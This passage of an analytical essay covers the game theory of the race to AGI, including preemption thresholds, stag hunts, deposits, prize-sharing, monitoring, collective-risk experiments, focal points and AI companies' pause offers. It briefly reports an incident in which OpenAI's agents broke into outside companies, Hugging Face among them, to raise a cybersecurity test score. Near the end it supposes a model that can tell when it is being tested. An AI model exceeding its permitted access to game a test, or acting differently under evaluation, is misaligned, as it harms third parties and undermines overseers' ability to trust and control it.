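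Tan thinks the heads of AI companies already reason this way. He cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to gain leverage over the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk's decision to found xAI as a corrective to rivals he considered misaligned. Amodei and Musk cannot both be right that their own company is the safer developer, but the premium depends only on what each believes.

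The premium also depends on the first deployment shutting the rival out. If the rival can still deploy its own system a year later, going first adds the risk from the first system without removing the risk from the rival's. Roussel and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their model, in which the race ends as soon as one state wins.

Under the same formula, danger restrains a player that considers its own system less safe than its rival's. If its system is 75 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 80 percent, its threshold rises from 2 to 2.7 as *D* rises from 10 to 20. Few developers would say their own system was the less safe one, though a developer that had skipped its tests to catch up might know it.

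### What waiting has to achieve

In the RAND table, as in Tan's game, the shared harm no longer affects a side's choice once its rival accelerates. Tan attributes the apparent conflict between his result and the stag-hunt models to timing. The RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, while his game starts with the race under way and treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

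His conclusion depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that the rival might wait too, that each player chooses once, and that each has an even chance of being first if both deploy. With *V* at 3 and *D* at 10, the payoffs are:

| | Second player waits | Second player deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **First player waits** | 0, 0 | −2, −0.6 |
| **First player deploys** | −0.6, −2 | −1.3, −1.3 |

This is a stag hunt. A player should wait if it is at least 54 percent sure that the other will. If *D* is 100, 4 percent is enough. As in the RAND model, the players need less trust in each other when the catastrophe is larger.

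Fear of a catastrophe restrains an actor only if the actor thinks its own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. In the stag hunt, restraint does make it less likely, as long as the rival is waiting too.

Restraint can also help by giving safety research more time. Suppose the rival will certainly deploy, but not until research has raised the chance of safety from 80 to 90 percent. If *V* is 3, a player that deploys now can expect 1.4 − 0.2*D*, and a player that lets the rival go first can expect −0.1*D*, so waiting is better if *D* is above 14. Tan leaves this out by assuming that the rival would deploy at the same moment and with the same level of safety.

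In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), a pause by the leader does reduce the danger. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI advances and less as its rival's does.

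Suppose that safety advances half as fast as AI can. Racing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20 percent a year, and a rival racing at full speed lowers them by 10 percent. If both race, profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by only 5 percent, but without risk. Suppose also that the risk is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is. There are then three cases:

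- If the risk is below 5 percent a year, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, both are equilibria.
- Above 10 percent, restraint is an equilibrium and an all-out race is not.

In the last case, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. It gives up 10 points of profit growth but avoids a larger risk until the rival catches up. This is the opposite of Tan's result. It follows from the assumption that only the leading system is dangerous, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer for a while. If careless laggards can also cause a disaster, the leader gains less by slowing down.

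A pause can help even if it doesn't reduce the immediate danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops does not reduce the risk while its rival carries on. But if the rival sees the stop at once and the risk is high enough, it prefers to stop too. The first firm knows this, so it can stop, confident that its rival will follow.

A little evidence suggests that developers do not regard their rivals' acceleration as inevitable. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would call for a pause if all his rivals were sure to join it. His remark, made at a conference, does not commit anyone to a pause, but the question would be irrelevant to a player in Tan's game, for whom the rival never pauses.

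### Making the leader pay

If the payoffs are the problem, a government could try to change them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that a developer's risks do to others, and the contest for the prize. Tan offers one remedy for the harm and another for the contest.

To remedy the harm, he proposes that a developer place a large sum with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond before deploying AGI. The developer would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. It has to pay in advance because nobody would be left to collect after an extinction.

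The deposit, *K*, appears in the leader's payoff but not in the follower's, so it does not cancel. When *S* is zero, the preemption threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − π)*K*)/π. In the example with *D* at 10, a deposit of 5 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 2.5, which halves the suicide region. A deposit of 10 eliminates the region, and a deposit of 20 raises the threshold to the social threshold of 6.25. Tan recommends the larger sum, 2*D*, because the disaster would cost each of the two players *D*.

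In his formula, the leader loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but in his description the developer forfeits it for any uncertified deployment, whether or not it does harm. A guaranteed penalty deters more than a possible one, so a deposit of 4 under the stricter rule would deter as much as a deposit of 20 under the formula.

Tan concedes that no company or state could post 2*D* if *D* is the cost of global ruin, and two-fifths of *D* would hardly be easier. He sees the deposit as most useful against disasters that people would survive and whose damage regulators could estimate, such as a failure of critical infrastructure. A partial deposit would still deter somewhat, but a leader that expects to dominate the world may be willing to lose it.

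### Sharing the prize

The other remedy is to give the follower part of the prize. A player that is sure of a good second place has less reason to rush. In the example, raising *S* from 0 to 0.2 moves the preemption threshold only from 1.25 to about 2.1, but at 0.4 it reaches 6.25. The survival and social thresholds are then also 6.25, so the suicide region is gone. In general, the share that closes it is

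*S*\* = (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*).

With *D* at 100, this comes to 0.49. As the catastrophe gets worse, the deposit grows without limit, but this figure stays below one half. At exactly one half, nobody would pay to be the leader, because the follower would get the same benefit without paying.

Some losses from delaying AGI could be permanent, since people might die waiting for cures it could have provided. Tan doesn't account for this when arguing that it is better to share too much than too little because the gains lost to a delay are finite and recoverable, while ruin is neither.

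Tan takes the idea of sharing from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). *The Windfall Clause* proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating a large part of any profits above a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law permits such a commitment.

Tan describes the clause as a treaty mechanism that guarantees the second mover a payoff. A company's promise to donate to the common good is different, because it gives a losing company no special claim on the donations. A losing state might receive some of the money, but money would do little for a government that feared military domination.

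### Who could enforce either remedy

Kapelko objects that both remedies need someone who can coerce the players, and no world government exists to coerce the United States and China. This matters less for companies, since two American developers answer to the same government, which could demand a deposit from each or hold the winner to a promise to share.

Between states, sharing is also hard to guarantee. The leader can promise to share while the rivals are roughly equal, but nobody can force it to keep the promise once it has a decisive advantage. A follower that foresees this will not count on its share, so the race goes on as if *S* were zero.

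Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary scheme in which a matchmaker would help AI developers share computing power, data and research ideas, for a fee on each deal. Developers would join because the deals were profitable. The fees would pay for safety research, which would raise π until the suicide region closed.

The deals would also speed up development, so the fee has to be large enough to offset that. Kapelko shows that if too much of the research improves capabilities as well as safety, adding more deals cannot make the scheme work. The scheme also works only if the follower gets at least something. With *S* at 0.1 and *D* at 10 in the running example, the region closes only when AGI is 98.75 percent likely to be safe. At that point the researchers would have more or less solved the safety problem, and the race would matter much less.

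### Would a warning shot help?

Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster would stop the race, although many people expect such a warning shot to frighten governments into cooperating. His three examples are a trading system that sets off a financial crash, a power-grid system that cuts off hospitals, and a group that uses open-weight models to make a new pathogen. People might raise their estimate of *D* after such a disaster, but *D* cancels out. A higher *D* would even speed up the race if each side believed itself to be the safer one.

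An accident is evidence about how likely AI systems are to fail as well as how much harm a failure would do, so it would probably change the players' estimate of π too. If that estimate fell from 80 to 40 percent, the preemption threshold would double to 2.5, because a system that probably won't work is a less attractive prize. This would slow the race a little. But the survival threshold would rise much further, to 17.5 with *D* at 10, so the players could still deploy when they shouldn't.

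An accident's effect also depends on whose system failed. The saviour premium grows if it was the rival's. A player whose own system failed may now think itself the less safe one, in which case a higher *D* holds it back.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that minor accidents could also help by provoking a public backlash that stalls development and so reduces the first-mover advantage. In Tan's model, this would mean a lower *V* or a higher *I*, neither of which cancels out.

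If the players are in a stag hunt, even a higher *D* helps, because each player then needs less trust in the other. An accident that everyone sees is especially useful, because each player knows the other saw it too.

No AI disaster has been large enough to settle the matter. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments responded quickly to experts' warnings in 2023, with an international summit, a declaration by 28 countries and a network of safety institutes. But none of these stopped anyone from building a more capable system.

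As one exception, Tan allows that a warning shot could work if it led regulators to impose liability or prize-sharing. This is a large concession, because people who put their hopes in a warning shot mostly expect it to work through new rules.

### Could monitoring start a final sprint?

Tan argues that monitoring would stabilise the early part of a race but destabilise its end. If the leader can confirm that its rival is years away from AGI, it can safely wait until deployment is worth the risk. But if the laggard learns that the leader is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own rather than lose. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a shared prize.

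Some experimental evidence supports the worry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices between safe and unsafe development depended partly on the state of the race.

Under Tan's own formulas, a sprint is less likely than he suggests. If the leader's system is 80 percent likely to be safe and the laggard's rushed one only 50 percent, the laggard would need *V* to be above 8 to gain from sprinting when *D* is 10, and above 62 when *D* is 100. The danger restrains the laggard in this case because its sprint would replace a safer deployment with a riskier one.

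This changes if the follower fears being dominated. Tan's model gives a follower with no share of the prize a payoff of zero when the leader's system is safe. But if the follower considers domination half as bad as ruin, it should sprint whatever *V* is.

Secrecy may not be any better. A state that cannot see its rival's progress may assume the worst and deploy early, as Tan says. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new system for a time before deploying it. The longer they can hide it, the further ahead a cheat can get before its rival responds. In the numerical example above, with a discount rate of 15 percent and a disaster risk of 6 percent a year, firms can sustain mutual restraint only if they can hide their progress for no more than about two years. At a risk of 8 percent, the limit is about eight years. These limits may be too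 generous, because in the model a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it.

Faster monitoring is not always better, according to *Racing to Ruin*. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm fears the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. In one example, a continuing race would lead to disaster after a year on average, and each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive, two reasonable firms can still both stop at once. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they race until disaster because each prefers to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a reasonable rival will follow soon enough.

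## What groups do in experiments when all stand to lose

The race models describe what calculating players should do. Experimenters have watched what people do when a whole group will lose its money unless its members give up enough of it. Most of these experimenters had climate change in mind, but in their games, as in the AI race, restraint requires each player to give something up, and the disaster hits everyone.

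### Paying to avert a shared loss

Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard version of this experiment in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six students received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then saw what the others had paid. If the account reached €120 by the end, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they knew from the start. The fair share was €2 a round, or €20 in all. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

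| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | What a player keeps after paying the fair share to a group that succeeds | What a player can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 percent, the players had no good reason to pay. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that reaching the target is an equilibrium only if the risk is at least 50 percent. Like Hunter Ash's threshold for doom, this figure would be lower if the disaster were worse. At 90 percent, each player could expect five times as much money if the group reached the target as if nobody paid, yet half the groups failed. The ten groups collected about €118 each on average, just short of the target.

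Huynh and colleagues also ran the game with AI models instead of people. Four of the five models contributed roughly their fair share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when there was no risk and contributing was a pure loss. Several models correctly identified the more profitable choice when asked, but this hardly affected how much they contributed. In groups that mixed two models, one player that stopped contributing in the last round often made the group fail, even though the other members had contributed exactly their share. Human players contributed more when the risk was higher, so AI agents that contribute regardless of risk are a poor substitute for them.

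### Not knowing where the danger begins

Milinski's students knew that raising €120 would avert the loss. Nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI, the level of capability at which developers would lose control. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, predicted that uncertainty about the threshold would make cooperation fail, while uncertainty about the severity of the disaster would make no difference.

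The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the prediction in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten students had to buy enough poker chips between them to avert a loss. In one version, they knew they needed 150 chips and would otherwise lose €15 each. In another, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 each. In a third, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and in a fourth, both figures were uncertain.

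Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the catastrophe, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. When groups did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) estimates from this experiment and its successor that the chance of avoiding catastrophe was 85 percent with a known threshold and about zero with a threshold known only to lie between 100 and 200.

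The prices in that successor, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) describe in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, show why. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip also paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the buyer. To reach 150 chips, each player had to buy all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones.

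Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have done their part. A player who buys nothing saves €5.25, after subtracting the lost €0.05 payments, but loses €15. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, even a €10 loss would exceed the saving, so the player still buys.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. One more expensive chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, although the chip is worth €2 to the group. Everyone would gain if all the players bought more chips, but each player gains by letting the others buy them, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

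If players know the threshold but not how bad the damage will be, one missing chip can still bring the whole disaster, so a single player's choice can decide the outcome. Uncertainty about the threshold means that each chip lowers the chance of disaster only slightly, so no single chip seems worth buying.

### How much uncertainty is too much

By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15.8 chips (the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of a chip). Barrett and Dannenberg tested this cutoff with 500 students, in ten groups of ten for each range. Before buying, the players made non-binding announcements of how many chips they intended to buy.

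| Possible thresholds | What one more expensive chip returns to its buyer | Result | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the chip that completes the total | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 groups were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | No group avoided it | 55% |
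| 135–165 | €0.55 | No group avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | One group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to destroy cooperation. Most players kept their pledges when the range was narrow enough for cooperation to hold, but fewer than one in five did in the widest range.

These players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, whereas AI developers do not know the odds of each possible threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) reports mixed evidence on whether this makes matters worse. Some experimenters found that groups do better when they know these odds, and others found no significant difference.

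### Whether a warning restores cooperation

If uncertainty about the threshold is the problem, a sign that the threshold is near might solve it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people in Australia, using Milinski's ten-round game. They played in groups of six, and each person had $40. Groups that fell short of the target lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected message that narrowed the range.

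| What the group knew about the target | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had no effect on a group's chances. The precise one raised them from 42 to 61 percent, but with only ten groups in each condition, that difference was not statistically significant. Its effect on behaviour is better established, since groups given the precise warning paid significantly more in the last five rounds than groups given no warning.

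The groups could easily have ruled out catastrophe by paying a total of $132, or $22 a player, but only two of the ten did. Most aimed for $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster. Governments given a range of expert estimates of the danger point for AI might well do the same.

But the groups that never learned the target did much better than theory predicts. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that selfish players would have paid about $11 between them, but the actual players paid $101. Repeated contact may have helped, because these players could watch one another pay and respond over ten rounds, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose only once.

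In an experiment by Xu and Stangenberg, described in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026), contributions to the common goal rose when players could buy exact information about the threshold. They rose further when everyone could see who had bought it. In the paper's own theoretical model, which it applies to AI among other dangers, a player should buy such information only if it costs far less than contributing. Sharing the information with the group makes cooperation possible in the model at lower levels of risk. By this reasoning, AI companies that publish their tests for dangerous capabilities help their rivals, but a company has little selfish reason to run tests that cost nearly as much as holding back.

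### When the least careful player decides

In all of these games, generous players can make up for stingy ones. That is not possible if one reckless AI project is enough to cause a catastrophe. The closest laboratory parallel is the weakest-link game, a stag hunt for many players, which van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) made famous in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7. Effort is costly, and the group's success depends only on the lowest effort that anyone chooses. These are some of a player's earnings in dollars:

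| Player's own effort | Lowest effort in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Players in this game have no incentive to cheat, because if all the others choose 7, the highest effort, a player does best by choosing 7 too. Yet Crawford's (1991) *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* reports that in groups of 14 to 16 students, 72 percent were choosing the lowest effort by the tenth round. The experimenters then made effort free for some of the groups, and within five rounds 96 percent of the players chose the highest. Even after this success, 84 percent were back at the lowest within five rounds of effort becoming costly again.

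Pairs behaved differently. When they stayed together, 90 percent of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but efforts showed no clear trend when players changed partners every round.

Much of the gap between pairs and large groups arises because a player in a large group needs to be surer of each partner. Suppose a player is choosing between 7 and 1, and expects that anyone who does not choose 7 will choose 1. Compared with choosing 1, choosing 7 gains $0.60 if everyone else does the same and loses $0.60 otherwise, so it is worthwhile if the chance of unanimity is above 50 percent. The player therefore needs to be more than 50 percent sure of a single partner, but more than 95 percent sure of each of fifteen independent partners.

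Other experimenters have repeated the large-group result with as few as six players. But Devetag and Ortmann surveyed the later literature in *When and Why?* (2006) and concluded that such failures are probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. Groups do better when the prize for success is larger, when the same people keep playing together, and when they have many rounds to experiment and lose little by doing so. One experimenter got large groups to succeed by starting with small ones and adding members slowly, making sure each newcomer knew the group's record.

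Talking also helps, and even a message stating only the effort level a player intends to choose can bring a group to the best outcome. In games where players pay to avert a loss, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, although it had no effect on committed free riders. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which three of six players had to pay the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Without pledges, the groups' payments remained unequal. When players could make pledges, the three who had paid nothing offered to pay more, the others believed them, and many more groups avoided the loss.

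A promise is less useful if the speaker would gain from being believed even when planning to break it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about stag hunts, and Devetag and Ortmann cite two experiments that support him. The race to AGI probably has this feature. In the RAND model, a country that accelerates does better if its rival is careful, so it would urge its rival to be careful whether or not it planned to be careful itself. The rival would therefore learn little from hearing it.

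### From students to governments

The danger point for AI is at least as uncertain as the thresholds that Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed to meet, which seems to make restraint based on fear alone less likely. But the 15.8-chip line depends on the size of the loss. If each player had stood to lose more than €95 instead of €15, buying enough chips to avoid the loss would have been an equilibrium even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200.

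The same calculation works for AI. Suppose a developer gains 1 from each step up in capability and would lose 100 if it lost control, and its rivals are holding back. If control is equally likely to fail at any of the next 50 steps, the next step carries a 2 percent risk and an expected loss of 2, so the developer should stop. If it is equally likely to fail at any of the next 200, the expected loss is only 0.5, and the developer should go on. A larger loss also favors stopping, so someone who believes that losing control would mean human extinction, and that extinction is vastly worse than any gain from one more model, can accept the experimental results and still expect a rational developer to stop. Someone who thinks the accident would be bad but survivable should expect the developer to continue.

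These experiments also leave out the strongest motive for racing, which is the chance to dominate others or the fear of being dominated. A student who paid while the others held back lost a few euros. No player had a lead to defend or could use the prize to dominate the rest. In the weakest-link game, choosing the lowest effort guaranteed a player $0.70 whatever the others did, but a developer that races has no guaranteed minimum if the race ends in a loss of control. Adding a fear of domination would presumably make cooperation harder, though it would take an experiment to find out by how much.

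In other ways the students had a harder task than governments do. They were strangers, had an hour or two at most, and could not punish anyone who failed to pay. Governments can take years, and they can threaten trade restrictions or stronger penalties. However, Milinski's students saw on their screens after every round what each player had paid, while governments would need inspectors to check what other countries were doing.

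Barrett and Dannenberg conclude from their failed groups that when people cannot locate a danger precisely enough for fear of it to deter them, they have to create a deterrent themselves. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, whose members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. A limit on compute would give AI developers a known threshold, but exceeding it would not in itself cause a disaster, so other countries would have to penalize those who exceeded it.

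## How rivals can coordinate without a common framework

Enemies have sometimes kept to the same limit during a war. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it on the battlefield. Both had accepted a ban in 1925, but nobody could have enforced it by 1940. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), thought that the simplicity of the limit helped. Two enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, but they would have to talk to agree on how much gas to allow, where and against whom.

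### A line that both sides would guess

Schelling tested this kind of guessing on people he knew. He asked 42 of them to call heads or tails, hoping to match a partner they could not talk to, and 36 called heads. Two people drawn from that group would match about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. He also asked where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon has no advantage over 11:40 except that each person expects the other to think of it. Such answers are now called focal points.

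A tacit limit between rivals has to be conspicuous for the same reason. A breach also has to be visible, because each side holds back in the expectation that crossing the limit will release the other. The limit on gas met both conditions, since the soldiers who breathed it would have known at once. Britain and Germany also held back at first from bombing each other's cities, but a bomb meant for a dock can land on the houses beside it. In August 1940 German aircraft hit central London, apparently by mistake, and British aircraft bombed Berlin the next night.

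Here is how some possible lines for AI compare:

| Possible line | Would both sides think of it? | Could a rival see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system decides to launch a nuclear weapon | Yes, it is as simple as "no gas" | Hardly, since software inside a command system is invisible from outside |
| No training run above 10²⁶ operations | Perhaps, since it is a round number that several countries already use | Partly, since satellites show data centres but not what the chips are computing |
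| No AI system designs its successor without people | Yes in principle, but a company can hand over its research a little at a time | Only from inside the company |
| No public release of a powerful model's trained parameters | Less likely, since "powerful" has no obvious cutoff | Yes, at once, since anyone can download them |

The compute line has come closest to emerging without negotiation. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both apply extra scrutiny to systems near 10²⁶ operations, and a bipartisan draft bill in the United States proposes a comparable threshold. The article suggests an international band from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. A band is a much worse focal point than a line, because each country could honestly claim to respect the end it preferred. The two ends are also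 far apart in practice. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the bottom of the band in about a month and the top in about ten months.

These thresholds also only mark which systems deserve attention. 10²⁶ would come too late as a ceiling because leading developers have already passed it, and a tacit limit is easier to keep when nobody has crossed it yet.

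### Steps that a rival can match

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of deployment this way. By contrast, the START treaty on long-range weapons, which the two countries signed in July 1991, took nine years to negotiate.

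Nobody could check most of it, because the two sides arranged no inspections and gave each other no verified count of warheads. A satellite might show that a missile unit had left its base, but not whether its warheads had been dismantled or stored. American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its commitments on warheads for its ground forces. The State Department still puts Russia's stock of non-strategic warheads at between 1,000 and 2,000.

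The arrangement survived this because neither side had much to lose if the other cheated. Each kept thousands of long-range weapons. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so American nuclear artillery in Germany no longer had an obvious target, and after the failed coup in Moscow that August, Bush had reason to worry about who would end up with the Soviet warheads. He would probably have been better off withdrawing his own weapons even if Gorbachev had done nothing. This was close to the case in Conitzer's game where each developer abstains whatever the other does.

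The psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended something similar in 1962. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to reciprocate, then takes a larger step if the other does. The side that starts needs to know only that it could survive being exploited once and that it could tell whether the other had responded. The method therefore suits rivals who are giving up things they can spare. A country that expected to lose its independence if it fell six months behind in AI could not risk a six-month pause as its first concession.

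### What the AI companies have promised

In June 2026, Anthropic ended an essay on recursive self-improvement with an offer. If other developers near the frontier slowed down in a way that it could verify, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" (quoted in Lawfare). This predicts what the company would do but does not commit it to doing so. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the proposal came with strict limitations. The Council on Foreign Relations described it as an extremely complex form of arms control, since by Anthropic's own account several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to agree. The day before the essay was published, OpenAI had taken a different position, arguing that democratic governments should set the rules, and not "private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

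Two companies can each sincerely promise to stop if the other does, and both can still carry on at full speed without breaking their word, because neither has seen the other stop. They are still in a stag hunt with the same two equilibria, in which both stop or both continue. The promises help only by making each company a little more confident that the other would follow if it stopped first.

An assurance contract would be a stronger form of coordination. Each company would sign a commitment to pause on a given date, which would take effect only if every other company on the list had signed by then, so no company would risk pausing alone. But such a contract is also an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce, which American antitrust law generally forbids. Companies that slow down in parallel without an agreement face less legal risk, although the Federal Trade Commission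 has sometimes acted against firms that publicly invited competitors to hold back. The law therefore has the perverse effect of favouring the weaker form of coordination. Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

In an accident in July, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government in a statement to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

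In September, Amodei (2026) made part of the conditional offer unconditional in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. His other two steps, common limits among companies in democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments, still depended on others. Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace.

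The sequence resembles 1991, but the companies had matched one another's statements more than their actions. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, list what was still missing: a standard for what counts as a slower pace, a way to check compliance, and a government willing to allow it. President Trump had indicated he was not interested. Leicht adds that not all leading developers were on board, and one major defector would leave the risk almost as high as before.

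Anthropic took further steps alone in November. Its embedded evaluators had started work by then, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one, and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between 14 days and 60 roughly measures how much longer he would have Anthropic wait if its rivals had to do the same.

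Amodei relies on what he calls a race to the top to make other companies follow. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have the same effect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this makes up for the harm. He replies that Anthropic leads by building ever more capable systems, which pushes its rivals to do the same, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that Anthropic's example would still have some influence if it were behind. They disagree about how safe the best current practice is. Spreading it is worth some extra speed if it is nearly good enough, but Mowshowitz considers it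 "woefully inadequate".

### The same rule for different reasons

Two governments can adopt the same rule without agreeing why. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. People can agree to protect an endangered species, for example, even if one values it for its own sake, another hopes to find a medicine in it, and a third thinks God made it. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that participants in the United Nations' discussions of human rights in the 1940s said they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

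In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to two groups of AI researchers, one worried about present harms such as discrimination and the other about disasters from more advanced systems. The groups competed for attention and often dismissed each other's concerns, but Stix and Maas argued that both could support many of the same policies. Rival states are a harder case because, unlike researchers who back the same bill, they have to worry that the other side is secretly breaking the agreement.

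Still, something like this has happened with testing before release. GCSP notes that in June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days of access to the most advanced models before release. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework requires tests for extremely dangerous capabilities before release, and GCSP sees official Chinese standards heading the same way. The American scheme centres on cybersecurity, while China's rules for public chatbots have also long reflected the government's wish to control what chatbots tell people. Neither country has to persuade the other, or approve of its reasons, for both to test models before release.

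Parallel rules can survive a dispute between rivals because each government has its own reasons for following them. A government that tests models to protect its own power grid will keep testing them after a quarrel with its rival over Taiwan, and it doesn't need to know what the rival is doing.

The drawback of this independence is that nobody designed the rules to fit together. The American scheme explicitly does not make developers get permission to release a model, so a developer can decline to take part, and one whose model does badly can release it anyway. The Chinese laboratory's framework binds only that laboratory. A Chinese test for help with bioweapons and an American test for help with hacking could each pass a model that the other would fail. Governments that don't share reasons for their rules also have little to guide them when a new case comes up. Suppose a model passes every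 test but turns out to be able to tell when someone is testing it. A government that tests to prevent loss of control would treat this as an emergency, while one that tests for hacking might see no problem.

Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Parallel rules are most useful against dangers that a country can reduce at home, whatever others do, such as a terrorist getting help from a domestic company's chatbot. They do much less to slow the AI race, because a country that would slow down only if its rival did has no reason to require a slowdown in its own law first.

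### Threatening to sabotage a dangerous project

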